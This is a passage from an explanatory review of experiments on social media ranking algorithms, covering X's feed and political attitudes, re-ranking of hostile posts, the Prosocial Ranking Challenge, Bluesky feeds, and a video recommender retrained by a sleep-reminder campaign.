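| Finds the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 23.4% | 22.4% | −1.0 |
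| Does not view President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 41.0% | 40.2% | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | 9.8% | 10.0% | +0.2 |
| Follows political activists | 12.0% | 14.4% | +2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | 12.5% | 11.8% | −0.7 |

None of the effects of switching the algorithm off is statistically distinguishable from zero. The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The last two rows cover only the 2,387 participants who let the researchers look up which accounts they followed, including 556 who had started on the chronological feed.

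The researchers also combined all the questions on policies and current news into one index to reduce the risk of picking out chance results. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.21). The shift was 0.11 SD for policy priorities (0.02 to 0.20), 0.08 SD for views on the Trump investigations (0.01 to 0.16) and 0.12 SD towards the Kremlin's position on the war in Ukraine (0.03 to 0.21).

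Switching the algorithm off changed the combined index by only 0.02 SD, in the conservative direction. The published p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the change would have been about −0.12, far outside that interval. The two effects would also have summed to zero. They sum to 0.14 SD, nearly three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

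Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect a separate index of partisanship and affective polarization (the estimates were −0.004 SD for switching on and 0.002 SD for switching off). A statement from the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer. But identities are not entirely fixed, since another team changed affective polarization on X by re-ranking hostile posts.

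### How far to trust the X results

In the final survey, 85.4 per cent of participants reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time. In a smaller group whose feeds were recorded by a browser extension, the figure was 89.2 per cent. The estimated effect on people who complied was close to the intention-to-treat effect.

Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, about 18 per cent did not complete the last one, and people who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out. The researchers checked how much this could have distorted the results and concluded that it did not explain them. Sample size is a greater concern, because the main finding depends on two groups of about 600 people. The data are consistent with an effect anywhere between 0.04 and 0.21 SD, from a trivial change in most people's views to a large one for a feed setting.

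The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents (2,659 participants, counting supporters of smaller parties), while the views of the 2,306 Democrats hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Only 1,206 participants from all parties started on the chronological feed.

The experiment also can't measure the effect of seeing an algorithmic feed for the first time. The algorithm was the default on X, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it, and many had probably seen the algorithmic one before. If that earlier exposure had already affected them, the effect measured over seven more weeks would understate the total.

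### What the algorithm showed people

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts that participants would see in each tab. Posts by conservatives made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one. The share of posts by liberals rose less, from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent. The share from news organizations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. The algorithmic feed still contained almost twice as many liberal as conservative posts, which is unsurprising in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

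Among Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, but their views hardly moved. Among Republicans and independents, whose views shifted more, the share rose only from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. The increase in conservative posts alone therefore does not explain who changed their minds. The researchers suggest that people who already lean towards a message may be easier to persuade. The source of the posts may also have mattered, because the algorithm especially promoted activists from the user's own side.

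These findings do not establish whether X intended the shift or it was a side effect. That would require evidence from inside the company. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so a system that selects posts only for popularity could favour conservative ones if they drew more reactions. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), considers such a by-product plausible and adds that the same method could amplify other political views elsewhere. The experiment took place about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump, but the timing does not show whether the shift was intended.

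### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it introduces people to accounts that they then follow. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts, 15 of them conservative. The algorithm shows her posts from other conservative accounts, and she follows 12 of those too. She now follows 112 accounts, 27 of them conservative. If she returns to the chronological feed and all the accounts post equally often, about 24 per cent of the posts she sees will come from conservatives, up from 15 per cent before.

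After the experiment, the researchers compared what people would have seen in the chronological tab. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not, a relative increase of 60 per cent. The two groups' chronological tabs had not differed in this way before the experiment. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

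The figures for all four groups also fit a lasting effect on attitudes. On each of the three political questions in the table, people who switched the algorithm on ended up close to people who had used it all along. For example, 40.9 per cent of those who switched it on did not view Zelensky positively, compared with 41.0 per cent of those who had used it all along. The share was similar among people who switched it off (40.2 per cent) and clearly lower only among people who stayed on the chronological feed (33.4 per cent). However, these comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomized ones because they mix people who had chosen different feeds before the study.

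The data on followed accounts fit the explanation less well. Among long-term users of the algorithm, 9.8 per cent followed conservative accounts, compared with 11.7 per cent of people who had switched to it and used it for seven weeks. If the algorithm gradually leads people to follow conservatives, the long-term users should follow them at least as often. The groups that provided this information are small and may differ in other ways, so the gap could be due to chance or to who chose which feed.

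New follows may also be too few to account for the whole shift in attitudes. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people following any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points and the share without a positive view of Zelensky by 7.4 points. Some people who already followed conservatives may have followed more of them, and others may have changed their views after reading posts by accounts they never followed. The researchers randomized the feed but not which accounts people followed, so they can't separate these possibilities.

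Opinions may also persist on their own. Someone who becomes more sceptical of aid to Ukraine after reading a post can stay sceptical without following its author. Switching off the algorithm would then have little effect on that opinion, even if the person's feed returned exactly to its earlier state.

The asymmetry could instead reflect who the participants were. People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The results held when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics. But people who choose their own feed settings may differ in ways a survey does not measure, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts.

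Experiments in which people leave a platform indirectly test the explanation given by Gauthier and colleagues, because leaving removes the posts of followed accounts as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in 2018, whereas switching off its algorithm in 2020 did not. In a later experiment, leaving Facebook before the 2020 election slightly reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect missed the researchers' own threshold for significance. This pattern fits the explanation but does not strongly support it, because people who leave a platform also lose many other things.

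### Why switching off cannot settle the question

Long-time users have already formed opinions and followed accounts while using the algorithm. In an experiment that switches it off for some of them, both groups have that history. If the algorithm moved everyone's attitudes by 0.12 SD years ago and the change lasted, both groups will still be 0.12 SD from where they would otherwise have been, and the measured difference between them will be zero.

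Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) make the same point with a language app in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*. If researchers asked experienced Duolingo users to stop for a week, their fluency would barely decline, but this would not show that years of lessons had taught them nothing. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it means that removing a cause does not necessarily reverse its effect.

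The researchers who ran the like-minded experiment gave a similar warning. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded posts rather than increasing them, and they noted that an increase might polarize people more than a decrease depolarizes them. They also looked for signs that influence builds up over time and found no evidence that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook. This is only a partial check, because even fairly new users may already follow most of the accounts that would influence them.

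The Facebook and Instagram results therefore do not show whether switching the algorithms on had changed people's politics. The X result does not settle the question for those platforms, because X is more political and has different users and ranking. Researchers would have to introduce the algorithm to people who have not used it, but few such people remain on platforms where it is the default.

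Experiments on individuals also leave out effects that spread between users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the Facebook and Instagram experiments could not measure whether ranking encourages people to write different posts.

Such indirect effects can be larger than direct ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment in which a message let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the votes of people who saw the message would have captured less than a fifth of the total. Indirect effects can also work against direct ones, so a small effect on individuals doesn't even show whether the total effect is positive or negative.

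Unless a platform changes its feed for everyone, researchers can study such a change only by simulation. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then gave every simulated user a chronological feed. In the simulation, engagement fell modestly, users spread their retweets over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more in every month. The model reproduced month-to-month changes in this overlap only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61 between simulated and real values. It also tracks whom people retweet but not what they believe, so it can't show whether more mixed audiences would have changed anyone's beliefs.

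## Experiments that re-rank posts in live feeds

Gauthier and colleagues didn't need X's cooperation, but they could only move people between two feeds that X already offered. Researchers generally need a platform's help to test a ranking that no company offers, and they rarely get it, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a notice about a *Science* commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker. Some teams have avoided this problem by re-ordering people's real feeds inside the browser, or by building their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network that permits it. Unlike the Meta experiments, two of these studies changed how people felt about the political parties. The changes were small, and one of the largest reductions in polarization came from a ranker designed to inform people.

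### Re-ordering posts inside the browser

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts from X's servers and receives a batch in ranked order. A browser extension that the user has installed can intercept this batch before the page displays it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension that sends the posts to the researchers' server, where a classifier picks out the relevant ones, such as posts about politics. A language model then scores these posts, for instance by how hostile they are. The server returns the batch in a new order, and the page displays it as if X had sent it that way. The extension can also record what the user sees and insert short survey questions among the posts.

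Moving posts down is easier than moving them up. The platform sends only posts its algorithm has already selected, so researchers who want to show people other posts must take them from other participants' feeds or collect them from chosen accounts. Sending the feed through a second server also slows it down, which might put people off, so researchers have to send the control group's posts through the server too. The method works only on websites. Martin Saveski, one of its developers, told the journalist Simon Makin that doing the same with apps is "technically more difficult".

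### A week with fewer or more hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used the method on X during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). The team's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), lists eight attitudes that threaten democracy, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A language model counted how many of the eight each political post expressed, and the researchers treated a post with at least four as hostile. On average, participants saw 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile.

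The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. Everyone saw their usual feed for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one treatment group and added hostile posts that matched users' own politics for the other. In total, 1,256 people completed the study. The table gives the differences from the control group, with 95 per cent intervals for the main outcome. In the last two rows, the control group's figure comes first.

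| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 degrees (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 degrees (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
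| Sadness, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Share of posts liked | 4.96% → 4.15% | 4.48% → 5.46% |
| Share of posts reshared | 0.74% → 0.46% | 0.52% → 1.07% |

The two changes in warmth are about the same size, even though one group saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the other about 4 more. Each added post may have had more influence than each removed one, or the similarity may be a coincidence, since both intervals run from almost zero to more than 4 degrees. An engineer therefore couldn't use these results to predict what halving the number of hostile posts would do.

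The participants were existing X users, and their feelings still changed within a week of a reduction in hostile posts. Gauthier and colleagues had found no change in attitudes when they switched long-time users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Those users' feelings may therefore not be fixed, and reducing hostile posts may change feelings that a switch to a chronological feed does not.

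Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey the day after the study, so these effects were probably short-lived. The change in warmth lasted until that survey, and nobody measured it later. About 74 per cent of participants said the extension had not affected their experience on X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

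None of the differences in likes, reshares or time on X was statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement would be small, but their data are also consistent with a larger one. With hostile posts moved down, people liked about 16 per cent fewer of the posts they saw and reshared 38 per cent fewer, and a company would want to rule out losses of that size before launching the change. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts drew more than non-political ones, so a feed that ranks by engagement could spread hostility by promoting political posts in general.

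The team admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, which excluded about a quarter of those it screened. Allen and Tucker warn in Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* that what was true of Twitter four years ago might not apply to X today.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook and Reddit and compared several rankers. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, picked three of the entries and added two rankers of their own:

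- **Uprank Bridging** moves up posts and comments that a classifier rates as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moves down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
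- **Diverse Approval** replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable and engaging. It is a relative of the bridging-based feed on Burton's test platform.
- **Add News** inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15 per cent of what the user sees in a day.

The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election and included 9,386 Americans. About a seventh used each ranker, and the other two sevenths kept the platforms' own ranking. The rankers started between early September and late October, so people had used them for roughly three to four months by the last survey in January.

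In the table, the first three columns of results are in standard deviations and the last three in minutes a day. Bold figures differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranker | Affective polarization | News knowledge | Quality of experiences | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | +0.041 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.028 | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
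| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.019 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.019 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | −0.089 | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Pooled | **−0.027** | −0.024 | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40. The interval for that figure runs from a narrowing of 3.0 degrees to a widening of 0.1, so the evidence for an effect depends on the combined index. About half of the drop in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. People also became more trusting in general, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

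Daily use changed by 12 to 22 seconds. But people spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook in the browser and 3 on X, so this was a drop of about 7 per cent on Facebook and a rise of about 11 per cent on X. The researchers don't know why X differed. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief and stayed longer.

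The pooled figures for time may not describe all five rankers. They match the paper's figures for the two bridging rankers alone to within a thousandth of a minute, and the paper does not explain why. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. That would make the gain on X less than half the published figure.

The questions about experiences asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. Answers became slightly worse overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Jonathan Stray offers two possible reasons in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's newsletter. The team had not first tested the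 rankers on users and refined them, and reading more about the other party may be unpleasant, even for people it makes less hostile.

### News that changed feelings but not knowledge

Add News was the only one of the five rankers meant mainly to inform people, but it did not measurably increase their news knowledge. Its estimated effect was −0.089 SD (interval about −0.22 to 0.04), which is consistent with anything from a moderate loss of knowledge to a very small gain. It reduced affective polarization by 0.044 SD (interval about 0.01 to 0.08), the largest reduction of any ranker. This was not a complete surprise, because offering people opposing news outlets had also slightly reduced polarization in Levy's experiment.

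Each survey tested knowledge with only five recent political headlines, two or three of them altered to be false, and asked which events had happened. The added news might not have covered those events, because the software chose posts that resembled what the user had already been seeing. Someone whose feed was mostly about football could have received more football news.

The reason polarization fell is less clear. Levy thought his participants had come to understand the other side's reasons. Stray and colleagues' measure of empathy included a question about seeing things from the other party's point of view, but Add News did not improve that measure. The estimated effect was slightly negative but not significant. The news may have worked in some other way, perhaps by taking up space that more hostile posts would have filled, but the experiment did not test this.

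### Pooling, many outcomes and dropout

Stray and colleagues decided before the experiment to pool the results from the five rankers. Pooling makes a small effect easier to detect, and all five estimates for polarization are in the same direction. But the pooled result is for a mixture of rankers that no company would launch. The experiment was too small to tell the rankers apart on polarization, so Add News's apparent advantage over Diverse Approval may be due to chance. Pooling also hides that one ranker reduced daily time on X by half a minute while another raised it by nearly as much.

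The researchers also registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the outcomes were independent and the rankers had no effect, at least one result would still be significant about 40 per cent of the time. A strict correction for this would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in experiences, with a p-value of about 0.002, would meet that threshold, but the drop in polarization, at roughly 0.02, would not. The statistical evidence is therefore stronger for the unwanted effect than for the intended one. This correction may be too strict for polarization, though, since four of the five rankers were attempts to reduce it.

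Many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. The early losses can't have biased the comparison between rankers, because everyone saw their usual feed for at least the first two weeks. Later, people in the different groups completed surveys at similar rates. But those who remained may have been unusually patient or interested, and the recruiters screened more than 250,000 people to find them.

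The extension changed feeds only on computers, where participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms. Half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total, so most of what they saw was probably unchanged, which would make the measured effects smaller than those of a full launch. X may have contributed more to the drop in polarization than the other platforms did. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before their ranker started, polarization fell by only 0.015 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. That group was about half the sample, so the smaller drop could be due to chance.

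### What Bluesky users thought others believed

A feed can also change what people think about one another. If posts from a few furious accounts fill it, a user may conclude that most people are furious. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, which lets outsiders write feeds that draw on all public posts, so they didn't need a browser extension. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the study, which appeared in *Nature*.

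The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of people who post a lot and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

The engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), people on the engagement feed overestimated how much users in their network disliked the other party. According to reading notes on the *Nature* paper *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the increase in this perceived dislike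 was about 4.5 scale points after the election.

People on the engagement feed were also about 5 points less accurate in judging how acceptable others found toxic posts. Published accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network was less tolerant than it was. Kellogg's version is more likely to be right, because Brady had expected people who see more toxic posts to think others accept them, and both accounts describe the result as unexpected. He suggests that toxic posts often attract angry replies, which give the impression that everyone disapproves.

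These are changes in factual beliefs about other people, and they did not clearly carry over to users' own views. According to the reading notes, hostility between the parties rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant, and positions on issues did not detectably change. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.20 SD, so they could easily have missed a change as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. People on the engagement feed also did not interact more with toxic posts.

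The third feed reduced outrage and toxicity compared with the engagement feed, and helped people judge more accurately what others found acceptable. It did not significantly change how hostile they thought others were. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did, even though they rated individual posts as slightly less enjoyable. A company that optimized for ratings of single posts could miss this increase in overall enjoyment.

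It is uncertain how much of this came from limiting extreme accounts. Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team made no top-down decision about content and only evened out users' influence. However, Northwestern University described the ranking as also acting directly on toxic and constructive posts, so some of the drop in toxicity was an intended result of the formula. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a feed that limited extreme accounts regardless of what they wrote.

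### Comparing the effects

| Experiment | Intended effect | Users' own feelings about the parties | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts on X | Warmer or colder feelings towards the other party | 2 to 2.5 degrees in the expected directions after a week | Short-lived changes in anger and sadness |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Less polarization, or more knowledge for Add News | Gap about 1.5 degrees narrower, index down 0.027 SD | Worse experiences, no gain in knowledge, more time on X and less on Facebook and Reddit |
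| Bluesky, third feed compared with engagement feed | Less influence for extreme users and more accurate beliefs about others | No clear change | Greater enjoyment after the election |

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with 2.1 in the experiment on X and 0.96 in Levy's, and suggest that such effects may be replicable. The three figures are not directly comparable, because the X experiment measured only feelings towards the other party, while the other two measured the gap between feelings towards each party. If the thermometer followed the same pattern as the wider index, about half of the 1.5 degrees came from warmer feelings towards the other side, and the figure comparable to 2.1 would be closer to 0.7. Levy's 0.96 also applies only to people who accepted his offer.

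All of these effects are small for an individual. The researchers often express them as years of national change. Affective polarization in the US grows by about 0.6 degrees a year, so 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of growth, but this comparison doesn't show that feeds caused that growth. A review that the team cites found that one-off exercises such as conversations or quizzes narrow the gap by 5.4 degrees on average. There is serious doubt about how long those effects last, whereas a re-ranked feed can keep having an effect for as long as people use it.

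### If everyone's feed changed at once

In all three experiments, only a tiny fraction of the platform's users had their feeds re-ranked. Their friends kept the old feed, and creators had no reason to change what they wrote. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that a browser extension can't be used to study groups whose feeds all change together. Stray and colleagues suspect that their experiment lasted long enough for individual users to adjust, but it could not show how creators would respond.

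They expect a full launch to have larger effects. It would reach phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists might write more constructively if that earned them more readers.

Creators could also learn to write what the scoring software rates highly. The bridging rankers were originally meant to reward nuance, but the team removed that measure because the classifier mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had used that measure, writers could have gained readers by writing longer comments without adding nuance. Hardly any writer would notice such a reward in an experiment with a few thousand readers.

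If a new ranking caused the few people who write or promote hostile posts to post differently, everyone's feed would change. Their response would matter most, but experiments on ordinary users include few of them. In the Bluesky study, only 13.6 per cent of participants ever engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for three quarters of that engagement. Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are now building tools, called GreenEarth, that will let Bluesky users choose or create re-ranked feeds. Widespread use could show how creators respond, although people who choose a calmer feed may differ from those who don't.

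## A small boost that retrained a video recommender

A small change to a recommender can also retrain it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a campaign that may have done this. A large Chinese short-video platform promoted celebrity videos that urged people to go to sleep. Users in the campaign group then spent more time on the app late at night, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

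### One extra term in the score

The platform has over 400 million daily users. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app. For the campaign, 28 actors, singers, comedians and other celebrities recorded friendly clips, generally under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time for bed.

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform changed how it scored these clips for a randomly chosen 10 per cent of its registered users:

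score = f(user, video, context) + b × B

Here f is the ordinary score, which depends on the user model, the video and circumstances such as the time of day. The bonus b is a fixed number that the platform did not disclose to the researchers. B is 1 for a sleep clip between 1 and 5 a.m. if the user is in the campaign group and has not yet received one of the clips. Otherwise, B is 0.

If a video needed a score of 0.80 to reach the feed, a bonus of 0.06 would be enough for a video at 0.75 but not for one at 0.60. The bonus ended as soon as a video appeared in a user's feed, so each user got at most one boosted video, about one in 400 for a single day or one in 3,200 over the eight-day campaign.

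Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who were active on the first day, half from the campaign group and half from the control group. A sleep clip appeared in the feeds of 18.48 per cent of the campaign group and 2.26 per cent of the control group. Clips reached the control group because the ordinary ranking sometimes selected them too.

As a check, the researchers looked at the 68,520 people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, whom the boost could not reach. Their use of the app did not differ between the two groups. The researchers also checked people who had not used the app at those hours in the week before. Among them, late-night use was about 2 per cent lower in the campaign group, a borderline result. The reminder may therefore have worked as intended on some people who did not usually stay up.

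### From everyone assigned to the people reached

| Outcome during the campaign | Effect of assignment | Estimated effect on people reached by the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Total use | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time spent on videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Live-stream viewing | No significant change | No significant change |

The intention-to-treat effect was an increase of 2.18 per cent, or a little over two minutes a day for a typical user. Most people in the campaign group never saw a clip, so if the whole increase came from those who did, their increase must have been much larger.

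The researchers estimate the effect on people reached by the boost by dividing the effect of assignment by the difference in exposure. Assignment raised late-night use by 0.0574 SD on average, and the difference in exposure was 18.48 − 2.26 = 16.22 percentage points, so the estimate is 0.0574 ÷ 0.1622 = 0.354 SD. This assumes that assignment affected people only by putting a clip in their feed, and that the boost never prevented anyone from getting one. Both assumptions are plausible, since the bonus did nothing until a clip appeared.

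The figure of 92.85 per cent compares these people's increase in late-night use with the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at those hours. Everyone the boost reached was a late-night user, so their normal use was higher, and the figure overstates how much they increased their own use. If their normal use matched the average among late-night users, the increase would be about 60 per cent, which is still very large for one short clip.

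In weekly records, assignment raised late-night use by 13.8 per cent in the campaign week, 6.9 per cent in the following week and 3.6 per cent in week eight. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0 per cent higher for six weeks, though the evidence was borderline in three of them. After that, the difference was no longer significant.

### How a recommender can miss a taste

A recommender that rarely shows a kind of video gets few reactions to it, so if it underestimates a user's interest, the error can last a long time. Engineers counter this with exploration, deliberately showing videos whose appeal to the user is uncertain. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports a three-month study on another large video platform, in which exploration gave new and rarely watched videos more exposure and improved users' long-term experience. Luo and colleagues argue that the sleep campaign was "forced exploration".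 It showed people celebrity videos that the system had been undersupplying, and their reactions then changed the system's estimates of what they liked.

Their mathematical model adds another obstacle. Changing the recommendations has a cost, so the platform makes a change only if its new estimate of a user's taste is far enough from the old one. The range within which new evidence is too weak to cause a change is called the inaction zone. The new estimate is

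m′ = m + ω(θ − m)

where m is the old estimate, θ is the user's true taste and ω is the weight of the new evidence. The platform changes the feed only if m′ differs from m by more than a threshold.

Suppose the user's true taste for a category is 0.9, the system's estimate is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1. The system learns little from routine viewing about a category that rarely appears, so ω might be 0.1. The estimate then rises to 0.54, too small a change to alter the feed. If reactions to a boosted video raise ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.70 and the platform increases the category's share of the feed from 0.50 to 0.70. In the simplest version of the model, use is proportional to 1 − (taste − share)². Use would rise from 0.84 to 0.96, about 14 per cent, and stay there after the boost ended.

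The model shows how retraining could have caused the reversal, but not that it did. Luo and colleagues say they could not observe the model's threshold in the platform's real training. They also could not observe how far the system's estimates were from users' tastes, so they looked for signs of retraining in the feeds.

### Games gained more than celebrities

The table shows how the campaign group's feeds differed from the control group's. The changes are relative, so games' share of recommended videos rose 3.85 per cent, from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent.

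| Category | Normal share of recommendations | Change in campaign week | Change in weeks 1–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.26% | −1.00% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

A category's share can fall even when people get more videos from it, if the total number of videos grows faster. In weeks 1 to 8, the campaign group got 0.9 per cent more current affairs videos than the control group, but 0.8 per cent fewer videos about books.

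Games may have gained because the recommender treats some tastes as related. Luo and colleagues scored all 38 categories by how often each had appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign. Categories with higher scores tended to gain more share (p < 0.001), but the fit is loose. For example, music lost share even though 11 of the 28 celebrities were singers.

The time of day could also explain part of the shift. The ordinary score takes the hour into account, and people may prefer games and anime at 3 a.m. If the campaign group stayed up later for any reason, their daily feeds would contain more of both without any retraining. A comparison of feeds at the same hour would test this, but the paper doesn't report one.

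The changes in the feed also don't follow the changes in use very closely. The feed's shift towards games was as large in the eight weeks after the campaign as in the campaign week, while the effect on late-night use halved within a week. Some of the initial increase in use therefore probably had a cause other than the feed.

The category results are less certain than they appear because the analysis treats each day of a person's viewing as separate evidence. For total use in the campaign week, the effect is about 13 times its standard error with this method, but about 5 times with one record per person. That is still strong evidence, but some of the smaller category shifts might not be distinguishable from chance after the same correction.

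### Which users' feeds changed

If the system had to discover users' tastes, the effect should be largest for users whose tastes it had estimated least accurately. The researchers divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content they received before the campaign. During the campaign, the celebrity share of recommendations fell by 0.05 per cent in the group that had received the most. It rose by 1.13, 1.71, 0.62 and 0.62 per cent in the other four groups, ordered from most to least prior celebrity content.

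Luo and colleagues consider this pattern a sign of retraining. They suggest that the system already predicted the top group's tastes well and had correctly rated the bottom groups as uninterested, so its predictions had the most room to improve for people in the middle. But the subgroup results add little to the case for retraining. None of the differences between the groups is statistically significant, and retraining could also have explained a large effect in the bottom group, on the grounds that the system had underestimated those users' interest.

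### Novelty, persuasion, advertising and habit

Users often react strongly to something new and then get used to it. This is called a novelty effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), which draws on experiments at Microsoft, recommends long tests when users' reactions change gradually. Novelty could explain part of the early peak in late-night use, but a single clip is unlikely to have felt new for eight weeks.

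The clips might also have persuaded viewers that staying up was fun, or irritated them into ignoring the advice, much like the backfire effect. Luo and colleagues expect persuasion to fade once the clips stop, and see no reason it would shift feeds towards games.

Advertising is harder to rule out, because a celebrity's appearance can promote celebrity videos whatever the celebrity says. To test this, the researchers separated what the system recommended from what people played:

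videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

If the clips had worked as advertising, people should have become more willing to play celebrity videos and related ones in particular.

People became slightly more willing to play videos in almost every category. The rate rose by 1.18 per cent for celebrity videos and by 1.45 per cent for videos about pets. This increase was not clearly related to a category's celebrity score (p = 0.23), although the change in recommendations was. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had become better at picking videos within each category. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking did not cover, showed no increase, suggesting that people had not simply grown fonder of the app as a whole.

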